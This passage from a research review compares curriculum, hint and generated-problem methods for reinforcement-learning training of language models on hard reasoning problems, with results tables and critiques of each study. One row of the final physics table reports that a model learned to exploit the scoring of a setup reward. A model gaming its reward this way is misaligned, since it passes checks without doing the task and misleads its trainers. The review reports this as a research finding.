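Under the simplifying assumption that Δ is the same at every length, the signal from a 5-step problem is about 7,500 times as strong as that from a 45-step problem at Δ = 0.8, but only about eight times as strong at Δ = 0.95. Practice on short problems therefore brings longer ones into range by making each step more reliable. But as steps become more reliable, the factor 1 − Δ shrinks, which weakens the signal from the short problems. If the jump to the next length is too large, that signal fades before the longer problems produce one, and training reaches a long plateau.

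In small-scale tests with problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps, learning at each length carried over to the next. When the problems had only 5 or 35 steps, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero for the whole run.

These levels differ only in length. Harder mathematics problems may need an idea that no easier problem teaches, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover such cases.

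### Easy-to-hard schedules

The simplest curriculum for a language model follows a preset schedule. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) sorted problems into trivial, easy, medium and hard, and compared several schedules with balanced sampling, which draws equally from all four levels throughout training.

Their main method moves a bell-shaped curve across the levels, numbered k = 0 to 3. At step t of T, the probability of drawing from level k is proportional to

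$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x_t-k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad x_t=3\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

The setting σ controls how far the curve spreads over neighbouring levels, and a smaller β moves the curve off the easy levels sooner. If β and σ are both 0.5, then a quarter of the way through training 98% of the problems are easy or medium and 1% are trivial.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the hard level of three tasks, in percent. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about stacking blocks.

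| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| Balanced sampling | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| One level at a time, easy to hard | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Bell curve, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Bell curve, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Bell curve, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |
| Gradual shift along a cosine curve | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |

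Training on hard Blocksworld problems alone failed completely, but including the easier levels made some of them solvable. This is good evidence that easier problems can help a model learn to solve harder ones. The evidence for any particular schedule is weaker. In their main comparison, Parashar and colleagues report the best of three bell-curve settings for each task, which gives their method three chances to beat the alternatives. The best setting for Countdown did much worse than balanced sampling on Blocksworld, and the best setting for Blocksworld did little better than balanced sampling on Countdown.

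The results also seem to vary a lot between runs. The paper reports a score of 26.3% for balanced sampling on hard Blocksworld problems in one place and 21.1% in another. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, balanced sampling was slightly ahead of the best bell curve on hard Countdown problems (47.9% against 46.5%) but behind it on Blocksworld and MATH.

The paper also claims that curricula need fewer hard problems. On Blocksworld, the bell-curve run with β = σ = 0.5 used 3,580 hard problems, while the run trained only on hard problems used 12,800. But balanced sampling used 3,200, so the reduction comes from including easier problems, not from their order.

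According to a theorem in the same paper, a curriculum can need fewer samples than direct training on the final task. The theorem assumes that direct training takes m times as many samples as the final stage of the curriculum. The curriculum needs fewer samples overall if m is large enough to offset those used in the earlier stages, but the theorem doesn't show that m is that large for any real task.

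### Schedules that follow the model

A timetable can't tell whether the model is ready for the next level. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, used the training signal to decide. Their method, SEC, treats the choice of level as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them:

1. Each level has a score, which starts at zero.
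2. The trainer draws problems at random, more often from levels with high scores.
3. After the model's update, the trainer calculates the average size of the advantages on each level it used.
4. It moves each of those levels' scores part of the way towards that average.

The average advantage is largest when half the answers are correct, so SEC favours levels that the model solves about half the time. The average difficulty of the chosen problems rose during training and was higher for the stronger of two models.

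Chen and colleagues trained on the three easiest levels of each puzzle and held out the hardest for testing. They trained a separate model on MATH and tested it on AIME. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first try, for the hardest levels and for AIME 2024. Zebra puzzles are logic puzzles about who owns what, and ARC-1D asks for the rule that transforms a row of digits.

| Model and test | Random order | Easy to hard | SEC |
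|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Zebra puzzles | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC-1D | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Zebra puzzles | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-1D | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

SEC helped the smaller model on all four tests, but with the larger model it scored slightly below random order on two of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already learn from the harder problems, so it gains less from a curriculum. That fits the chain example. The AIME gains are very small, at six and nine more correct answers out of 240.

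The fixed easy-to-hard order did badly on Countdown with both models, possibly because it spent too long on problems they had already mastered. This kind of curriculum can therefore be worse than none.

SEC may be more useful when a model trains on several tasks at once. In one experiment that combined all three puzzles, accuracy on the hardest Countdown problems collapsed partway through training when problems came in random order, but stayed stable with SEC.

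*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to individual problems, favouring those with high learnability, defined as p(1 − p). It reports higher final accuracy than standard training, with as few as a third of the steps.

### Comparisons in which order made no difference

The most thorough negative result comes from *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), which compared random order with two easy-to-hard and two hard-to-easy curricula. It tested six models, used both supervised training and reinforcement learning, and gave every order the same number of updates. The tasks were two kinds of arithmetic word problem and a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The training problems were simpler than the hardest test problems.

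No order of training problems was consistently better than random. The table shows GRPO results, in percent, on the hardest word problems of two kinds. The first kind needs a chain of steps, each using the previous result, and the second needs one calculation with many quantities.

| Model and test | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 11 or more steps | 3 | 27 | 28 |
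| Llama-3.2-3B, 11 or more steps | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 11 or more steps | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 16 or more quantities | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 16 or more quantities | 10 | 87 | 85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 or more quantities | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training brought large gains on problems longer than any in the training set, whatever the order of the training problems. Order probably didn't matter because these models could already solve some problems at every training level. Among the three models, the lowest starting accuracy on the hardest training level of either kind of problem was 4%. At that pass rate, 28% of groups of eight answers include both correct and incorrect ones, so GRPO could learn from the hardest training problems from the start, without needing a curriculum.

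Mordig and colleagues tested only fixed schedules and didn't measure whether a curriculum helps a model reach the same accuracy sooner. Their results therefore don't rule out a benefit from a difficulty band that shifts as the model improves.

A study of supervised training also found no single best order. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same amount of data in each order. Easy-to-hard order was best on Sudoku (20.5%, against 16.4% for random order). Random order was best on programming (60.7%, against 58.0%). A curriculum that replaced half of each stage with random examples was best on generated arithmetic problems.

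To explain the differences, they measured how much a step of training on one level helps another. If g_i and g_j are the gradients for levels i and j, the relative transfer from j to i is

$$\text{Re}(i,j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{g_i\cdot g_i}$$

A value of 1 means a small step of training on level j helps level i as much as training on level i itself, and a negative value means it harms level i. On Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles strongly helped with easier ones, so a model that moved on to hard puzzles kept its earlier skills. The transfer was much weaker on the other two tasks, where the model needed continued training on easier problems. A schedule based on these measurements beat all three fixed schedules by 1.2 to 3.8 points.

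This is transfer from hard problems to easier ones, but the chain needs transfer from easier problems to harder ones. The measure is also hard to apply to levels the model never solves, where it would be most useful for RLVR. GRPO's gradient for such a level is zero, so the ratio is zero divided by zero.

### Generating the next level

If the pool has a gap, a trainer can try to make the missing problems. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, did this with programs that generate puzzles from adjustable settings. In a task about dice probabilities, for example, the settings are the number of dice and the number of faces. The method keeps a list of levels, each a particular combination of settings, and gives every problem a score called regret. If s of n rollouts are correct, then

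$$\text{regret}=\begin{cases}1-s/n & \text{if } s\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } s=0\end{cases}$$

With eight rollouts, regret is 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.125 for a problem solved seven times. SEC's measure would treat the two problems alike, so regret more strongly favours problems the model has just begun to solve.

At each step, the trainer mostly draws levels with high average regret. Sometimes it slightly changes one setting of a chosen level, which Faro and colleagues call mutation, and adds the new level to the list. Occasionally it adds a completely random level.

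Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on the dice task for 500 steps and tested on settings kept out of training. The table shows average accuracy over four runs.

| Source of training problems | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of levels, random order | 31.9 |
| Fixed set of levels, chosen by SEC | 33.3 |
| Fresh levels from the whole range at every step | 23.4 |
| Regret, with random new levels only | 33.5 |
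| Regret, with mutated levels only | 62.5 |
| Full method | 71.8 |

*DAPO*'s dynamic sampling reached 25.4% with the same number of rollouts. The methods with a fixed set of levels stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, while the full method kept improving to the end. It solved 72.6% of the hard problems and 20.7% of the extra-hard ones. None of the standard methods solved more than 5.5% of either group.

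Adding random levels hardly helped, so new problems alone weren't enough. Most random levels are probably either too easy or far too hard. Mutation makes small changes to levels the model is already learning, so the new levels are much more likely to be the next step towards harder problems.

The advantage was smaller in 200-step runs on other tasks, about four to six points with Qwen models. It was large again in a 500-step run where an Olmo model had to find the largest connected area in a grid (73.7%, against 52.0% for the best alternative). Comparisons based on short runs may therefore miss much of the benefit of a curriculum that keeps producing harder problems.

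Few subjects have a problem generator with convenient difficulty settings. One alternative is to link problems the model has mastered together, as Xu and colleagues did. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes another, used by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean. When AlphaProof can't prove a difficult statement, a language model writes very many variants of it, such as special cases, simpler versions and generalisations. AlphaProof then trains by reinforcement learning on these variants while it continues to work on the original. Nobody has to supply proofs, because Lean checks every step.

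At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after two to three days of training on variants of each. The variants can bridge the gap in difficulty between what the system can already prove and the target problem. But the contest result alone doesn't show how much they helped, because a longer proof search with the same computing time might also have solved the problems.

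### Accuracy and reach on the hardest problems

Most of these comparisons measured only first-try accuracy. Chen and colleagues averaged eight attempts, while Faro and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested a single answer built from the most probable tokens. A model can score zero on such a test even if it solves the problem once in 50 samples. Long training on five-digit multiplication alone also failed, which is stronger evidence because GRPO would probably have made some progress if the model had succeeded even occasionally.

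Parashar and colleagues are an exception. They trained models on MATH and gave them 32 tries at each problem on two harder benchmarks. With the Qwen model, the bell-curve schedule raised pass@32 on OlympiadBench from 33.3% under balanced sampling to 39.3%, and on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 16.7%, a gain of two problems. They also report that models trained with a curriculum stayed ahead of their base models as the number of tries grew. But 32 tries is few, so much of this gain could come from problems the base model could already solve with more tries.

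The best large-k evidence comes from the controlled runs of Zhang, Neubig and Yue. Training on problems just beyond the pretraining range raised pass@128 even on problems longer than those in the training set. Each run used one fixed range of difficulty, so the results support the idea of a chain but don't show what moving the range during training adds.

To measure that, researchers would have to train one model with a moving band and another in random order, using the same number of rollouts, and then give both models and their base model thousands of tries at the hardest level. In the four-level chain, both trained models would eventually far outperform the base model, so the band would have helped only if its model reached that performance sooner, or reached a level that the random-order model couldn't reach within the same budget.

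## How can a model learn from problems it never solves?

A curriculum stalls when no easier problem teaches the skills a harder one requires. Partial credit got the DELTA runs past this point, but most mathematics problems have a single final answer that is either right or wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for other sources of information, including known solutions, the answer key, stronger models and the model's own wrong answers.

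When a model then solves problems it used to fail, the new ability could come from reinforcement learning or from the added information. Two comparisons help separate these causes. In one, the model trains with the same number of rollouts but without the added information. In the other, it gets the information without reinforcement learning.

### Starting partway through a known solution

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They first tried changing the training method without giving the model extra information. They rewarded more varied output, loosened GRPO's clipping rule, and trained for pass@k instead of average accuracy, but none of these changes made more of the problems solvable than plain GRPO did.

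Mixing in easier problems worsened results on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which a model improves fastest where it already earns rewards, and those updates hold back its progress elsewhere. In an experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy one, learning on the hard problem slowed greatly when the easy problem was unrelated, but much less when it was equally easy and closely related.

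Their own method, POPE, uses human-written solutions:

1. Cut the solution at evenly spaced points, and find the shortest opening from which the base model reaches the right answer at least once. If no opening works, pick a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. Put the opening in the prompt, with an instruction to continue from it.
3. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems.

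The model never trains to reproduce the human text. GRPO reinforces only what the model writes after it.

Guided practice could also improve a model's unguided attempts, as an invented example shows. Suppose an unguided attempt reaches a useful intermediate result 1% of the time, and gets from there to the right answer 2% of the time. The pass rate is then 0.02%, so only 0.16% of groups of eight attempts include a success. Guided attempts start from the intermediate result, so the model can practise the remaining steps. If it learns to complete them half the time, the unguided pass rate rises to 0.5%, and 3.9% of groups include a success. GRPO can then also reinforce the steps that lead to the intermediate result. But if unguided attempts never reach that result, the guided practice doesn't help them.

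Models that write long reasoning often restate and recheck what the prompt gives them. Qu and colleagues argue that this brings guided attempts close to steps the model might write without help. When they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the opening it was given, it solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the unguided ones. This is good evidence that revisiting the opening helps the skill carry over to unguided problems.

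The table gives results in percent. HMMT is a mathematics contest whose problems were not in the training set.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, hard problems only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Same, with guides | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
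| Fine-tuning on openings and the model's own successful continuations | 5.1 | 24.5 | 30.1 |
| GRPO, 256 hard and 256 easier problems | 8.2 | 23.8 | 37.2 |
| Same, with guides | 14.3 | 38.9 | 38.1 |
| GRPO, 256 hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| Same, with guides | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

The base model solved 7.4% of the hard problems in 16 new tries each, although it had failed each one in 128 earlier tries, so it could occasionally solve some of them. Plain GRPO on the hard problems alone produced nearly three quarters of the total gain in pass@16, and the extra information in the guides added the other 10 points.

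The models had trained on these hard problems, so some of the gain may come from memorised answers. HMMT is a fairer test of new ability, and the guides added 6.8 points there when the model trained only on hard problems, but 0.9 and 3.4 points when the training set also included easier ones.

In the fine-tuning rows, models trained on the solutions without reinforcement learning did worse than models trained with plain GRPO and no solutions. People write solutions very differently from a reasoning model, and copying them damaged the model's own way of solving problems, so this result doesn't show that the solutions held little useful information.

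In the mixed training sets, adding guided copies also gives the model more practice on the hard problems. If the trainer draws equally from all prompts, the guided copies raise the hard problems' share of practice from 20% to 34% in the set with 1,000 easier problems. A control that repeats the hard problems without guides would show how much of the gain comes from the extra practice.

Shan Yang's comparison of 20 released models included two that were trained with hints. QuestA's developers put part of a solution in every training prompt, and KnowRL's added hints to about four prompts in five. These two models had the largest reach of the 20 on the 671 harder physics problems, at 1.8 and 1.5 percentage points. In 19 cases, one of them solved a problem in at least half of its eight tries after its base model had finished all eight of its own tries and failed each one. Thirteen of the 19 cases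 remained when Yang had a language model compare the answers. Training with hints may therefore have produced a small gain even outside mathematics. But KnowRL was trained on QuestA's problems, so the choice of problems could also explain why both did well.

### Offering a choice of answers

A trainer who has only the final answer can still use it to make a problem easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each problem in three easier forms. In one problem, the model must find the largest number of cells in a 9 × 9 board that can be cut along both diagonals without the board falling apart. The answer is 21. The easiest version offers 18, 21, 24 and 15 as choices, the next offers ten choices, and the third shows the answer as "2_". The model has to write out the full answer, not the letter of a choice.

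Each problem starts in the four-choice form and moves to the next form when at least half of the model's eight rollouts are correct. The last form is the original question.

The problems came from the hardest fifth of Big-Math. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 64 attempts at 8,922 of them, but many were faulty. One refers to a missing figure, and another asks which number has equal square and cube roots but has only 0 as its recorded answer, although 1 also works. Chen and colleagues kept the 958 problems for which GPT-5.4's most common answer in three tries matched the recorded answer. That probably removed many sound problems too, since GPT-5.4 had judged 5,922 to be complete and answerable. Filtering still helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 32.2% on MATH500 after training on the 958 problems and 24.2% after training on all 8,922, but it made little difference to Qwen.

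The table compares Cog-DRIFT with plain GRPO on the original problems, and with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the fill-in versions. None of the 192 hard test problems were used in training, and Qwen had failed each one 64 times. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. All figures are first-try accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | Base model | GRPO | Fine-tuning | Cog-DRIFT |
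|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, hard test problems | 0.0 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama, hard test problems | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 46.9 | 31.9 | 40.1 | 51.7 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 41.7 | 27.3 | 34.9 | 40.3 |
| Qwen, GPQA | 23.6 | 31.8 | 23.0 | 36.0 |

The result is clearest for Llama. Plain GRPO did not improve its accuracy on the hard problems, while Cog-DRIFT raised it to 8.6%, more than three times the accuracy reached with fine-tuning. The easier forms of the problems and reinforcement learning seem to have worked better together than either did alone, though the comparison is a little uneven because the fine-tuning used only one of the forms.

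Qwen improved even with plain GRPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be another case of Qwen models improving under uninformative rewards, or that occasional correct answers got training started. The second explanation doesn't require anything special about Qwen. If the average pass rate were 0.5%, close to the base model's rate on POPE's hard problems, one pass with eight rollouts for each of the 958 problems would produce about 38 correct answers. The 8,192-token limit may also have made some problems look harder than they were.

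Multiple choice also rewards guessing. Before training, accuracy on the four-choice versions was 33.8%. A model that knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same, and nearly two thirds of its correct answers would be guesses. A model that only guessed would have an 11% chance of moving on from the four-choice form at each visit, but only a 0.5% chance from the ten-choice form. GRPO may therefore have reinforced a lot of poor reasoning. Training on questions whose choices omit the right answer, and rewarding an arbitrary choice instead, would show how much of the benefit comes from including the right answer and how much from the multiple-choice format.

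The format could explain much of the gain on GPQA, which is itself a multiple-choice test. Both Cog-DRIFT's training and the evaluation required the model to give the text of the right choice. The base model scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen's pass@128 also rose, but by only one problem on each AIME contest and four of the 198 on GPQA.

### Building new problems from a solution

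Lu and colleagues created new problems modeled on hard ones. Before training anything, they tested whether having the right method would help gpt-oss-120b solve 98 problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Every attempt had ended normally, so the token limit did not cause the failures.

They collected correct solutions from five frontier models and extracted the essential steps and how they fit together, which they call a reasoning blueprint. For each hard problem, one of these stronger models then wrote an easier problem that used some of the same steps. With that easier problem and its solution in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 hard problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%.

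The help was in the prompt, and the model itself hadn't changed. It could evidently do most of the work once it had an example of a suitable method. A few of the 78 successes may have been luck, since the model can solve some problems in a second set of eight attempts even without help. A control with an unrelated worked example in the prompt would have shown how much of the gain came from the method.

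For training, Lu and colleagues built MagicBeanStalk, which turns hard problems into new ones of suitable difficulty:

1. A stronger model splits a hard problem into two or three easier ones, and splits those again where possible. It keeps a split only if the solved parts help a weaker model with the whole.
2. It writes harder variants of the smallest parts.
3. It combines the variants into larger problems with the same structure as the original.
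4. The trainer keeps the new problems that the target model solves in one to seven of eight attempts.

The target model then trains on these problems with GRPO, without access to the stronger models' solutions. To test whether this also helped with the original hard problems, Lu and colleagues retested the model on about 1,250 that it had failed eight times within 16,000 tokens. Given eight new attempts at each problem, the model solved 9.5% of them before training and 25.0% after.

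Asking the stronger model directly for variants of each hard problem worked almost as well, at 23.2%, so the elaborate method added little on the original problems. A more important missing control is ordinary training on problems of medium difficulty. That might also have helped with these 1,250 problems, for example by teaching the model to finish within the token limit.

The table shows average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks at two token limits, and accuracy on Apex-Shortlist, a set of 47 very hard competition problems.

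| Training problems | Eight benchmarks, 16,000 tokens | Eight benchmarks, 32,000 tokens | Apex-Shortlist, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.3 | 75.9 | 16.2 |
| Existing problems of medium difficulty | 67.1 | 72.0 | 18.9 |
| Direct variants | 66.4 | 75.6 | 20.6 |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6 | 77.4 | 27.1 |

With 16,000 tokens, the limit used in training, MagicBeanStalk gained 8.3 points. With 32,000, it gained only 1.5, and the model trained on existing problems fell below the base model. Much of the gain at 16,000 tokens probably came from finishing more answers within the token limit. The result on Apex-Shortlist is better evidence of improved problem solving, because the lead of nearly 11 points remained when the base model had twice as many tokens.

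Stronger models supplied information here too, because they determined what the target model practised. The direct variants came from the same stronger models but did worse, so MagicBeanStalk's way of building problems seems to matter. Neither comparison shows whether the trained model solves problems that the base model would still fail after hundreds of tries.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

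All these methods need at least an answer key, and most also need a solution or a stronger model. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, tried to train models on unanimous groups without added information. Their algorithm, RL-ZVP, penalises the answers in an all-wrong group and rewards those in an all-correct one. The size of the penalty or reward for each token depends on the model's uncertainty at that token. RL-ZVP keeps the standard GRPO update for mixed groups.

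When a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, the drift penalty controls the updates in plain GRPO. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports this from a run on 190 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either always or never solved in 512 attempts.

Penalizing wrong answers can help if the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 0.1% of the time. If training halves the probability of that wrong answer and the other answers gain in proportion to their current probabilities, the probability of the right answer rises to 0.55%. But if the model spreads its attempts over thousands of different wrong answers, making eight of them less likely hardly helps.

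Le and colleagues report that RL-ZVP improves accuracy over GRPO by up to 8.61 points on six mathematics benchmarks. Other teams have found much smaller gains. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a GRPO system for two small Qwen3.5 models. The average score on language tasks rose from 28.7% to 29.0% for one model and from 47.4% to 47.5% for the other. That GRPO system already revisited earlier problems, which may have left less room for RL-ZVP to improve it.

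*Beyond Entropy* (2026) points out that uncertainty doesn't show whether a token is right, so RL-ZVP may favour confused reasoning. When training used only unanimous groups, the paper's own way of weighting tokens beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 points on average. Those groups include problems the model always solves as well as problems it never solves. Yuan and colleagues came closer to isolating the never-solved problems with runs that trained only on groups with no successes. Any new ability in such a run would have to come from reinforcement learning, since the trainer adds no hints or solutions.

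### Imitating a stronger model

Distillation adds much more information, because the student learns from complete solutions written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model solved more problems than the base model at every number of tries. They concluded that distillation, unlike RLVR, can teach a model new ways of reasoning.

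Two differences may explain why this worked so well when fine-tuning on human solutions did so badly in POPE. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its checks and false starts, so a student can learn how to search for a solution as well as the solution itself. DeepSeek's student also trained on about 800,000 examples, compared with a few hundred hard problems in POPE.

The teacher's advantage could be knowledge the student lacks, or habits such as checking its work. To help separate the two, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the student on the teacher's solutions and another on an equal number of the student's own correct solutions, written with the same habits. Either way, the student's new ability comes from imitation, though some of it may originate in reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to train the teacher.

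Some methods use a teacher only where reinforcement learning fails. According to *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions, while RSTG makes the student imitate the teacher when every answer in a group is wrong. Any improvement in score from either method could come entirely from the teacher. Fine-tuning on the same solutions without reinforcement learning would test this.

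### Five ways of supplying missing physics

Shan Yang ran the most direct test of whether added information carries over to new problems, using Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The missing information was the physical setup, meaning the principles and quantities a solver has to choose before doing any algebra. Of 120 failures that Yang classified, 41.7% involved the setup or a physical concept and 1.7% were calculation errors.

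Putting the information in the prompt raised the share of 116 problems on which at least one of four attempts earned credit from 34.5% to 57.8%. A setup taken from a different problem raised it by only 1.7 points, so the improvement came from the content of the hint rather than its presence. The test with 98 problems lacked this kind of control.

Yang then trained the model on a set of physics problems that included 160 it almost never solved, supplying the setup in five ways. Yang tested it without help on 87 other hard problems. Plain reinforcement learning raised the score from 16% to 26%, almost entirely because the model finished more of its answers. The last column gives each method's difference from plain training in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

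| How the model got the setup | What changed in training | Difference on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in the prompt, gradually withdrawn | The share of setup facts it stated rose from 55% to 92% | +1 (−1 to +3) |
| Teacher's solutions added to all-wrong groups | It solved 59% of those problems, up from 12% | −5 (−8 to −3) |
| Reward for writing a correct setup first | The score for correct setups rose from 0.29 to 0.45 | −3 (−5 to −1) |
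| Fine-tuning on solutions that begin with questions about the setup | 99% of answers began with questions | Stayed at the base model's level |
| Reward for stating the setup when every answer was wrong | The model learned to exploit the scoring | Not measurable |

Each method changed the model's behaviour in training, but none beat plain training on new problems. A prompt with a generic checklist did about as well as one with the real setup. In a separate run, the model trained repeatedly on 60 hard problems, and its solve rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it didn't improve on 293 other hard problems. The model seems to have learned mostly about the specific problems it solved.

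One reason may be that a solution written with a hint is very unlikely without it. Let p_h be the pass rate with the hint and p the pass rate without it. For each correct guided solution, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the hint makes it, and let ρ be the average. Then

$$p\ \ge\ p_h\,e^{-\rho}$$

A small ρ would guarantee that success with a hint carries over to attempts without it. Yang measured values of 400 to 580 for the setup hint, which are too large to give a useful guarantee. Transfer is still possible. In a solution of 10,000 tokens, a hint that makes each token 5% more probable gives a ρ of about 490, and without the hint the model might still reach the same answer in different words.

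The experiment was also small, with at most 60 updates, about two passes over each problem, and only one run per method. The test could have missed a benefit smaller than about 3 points. Most of the hard training problems came from a different collection than the test problems, which made transfer less likely. POPE kept its guides throughout training and tested contest mathematics, where similar techniques recur more often, so the two results don't contradict each other.

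To look for transfer to problems closer to the training set, Yang wrote an easier twin for each of the 160 training problems, with the same physics and method but a different story. After plain training, twins of problems on which the model had earned rewards improved by 9.6 points more than the other twins. Part of this gap came from the model finishing more answers, and the gap's 95% interval included zero after adjustment for differences in the base model's scores. Among twins that both the base and the trained model could finish, there was no difference between the two groups.
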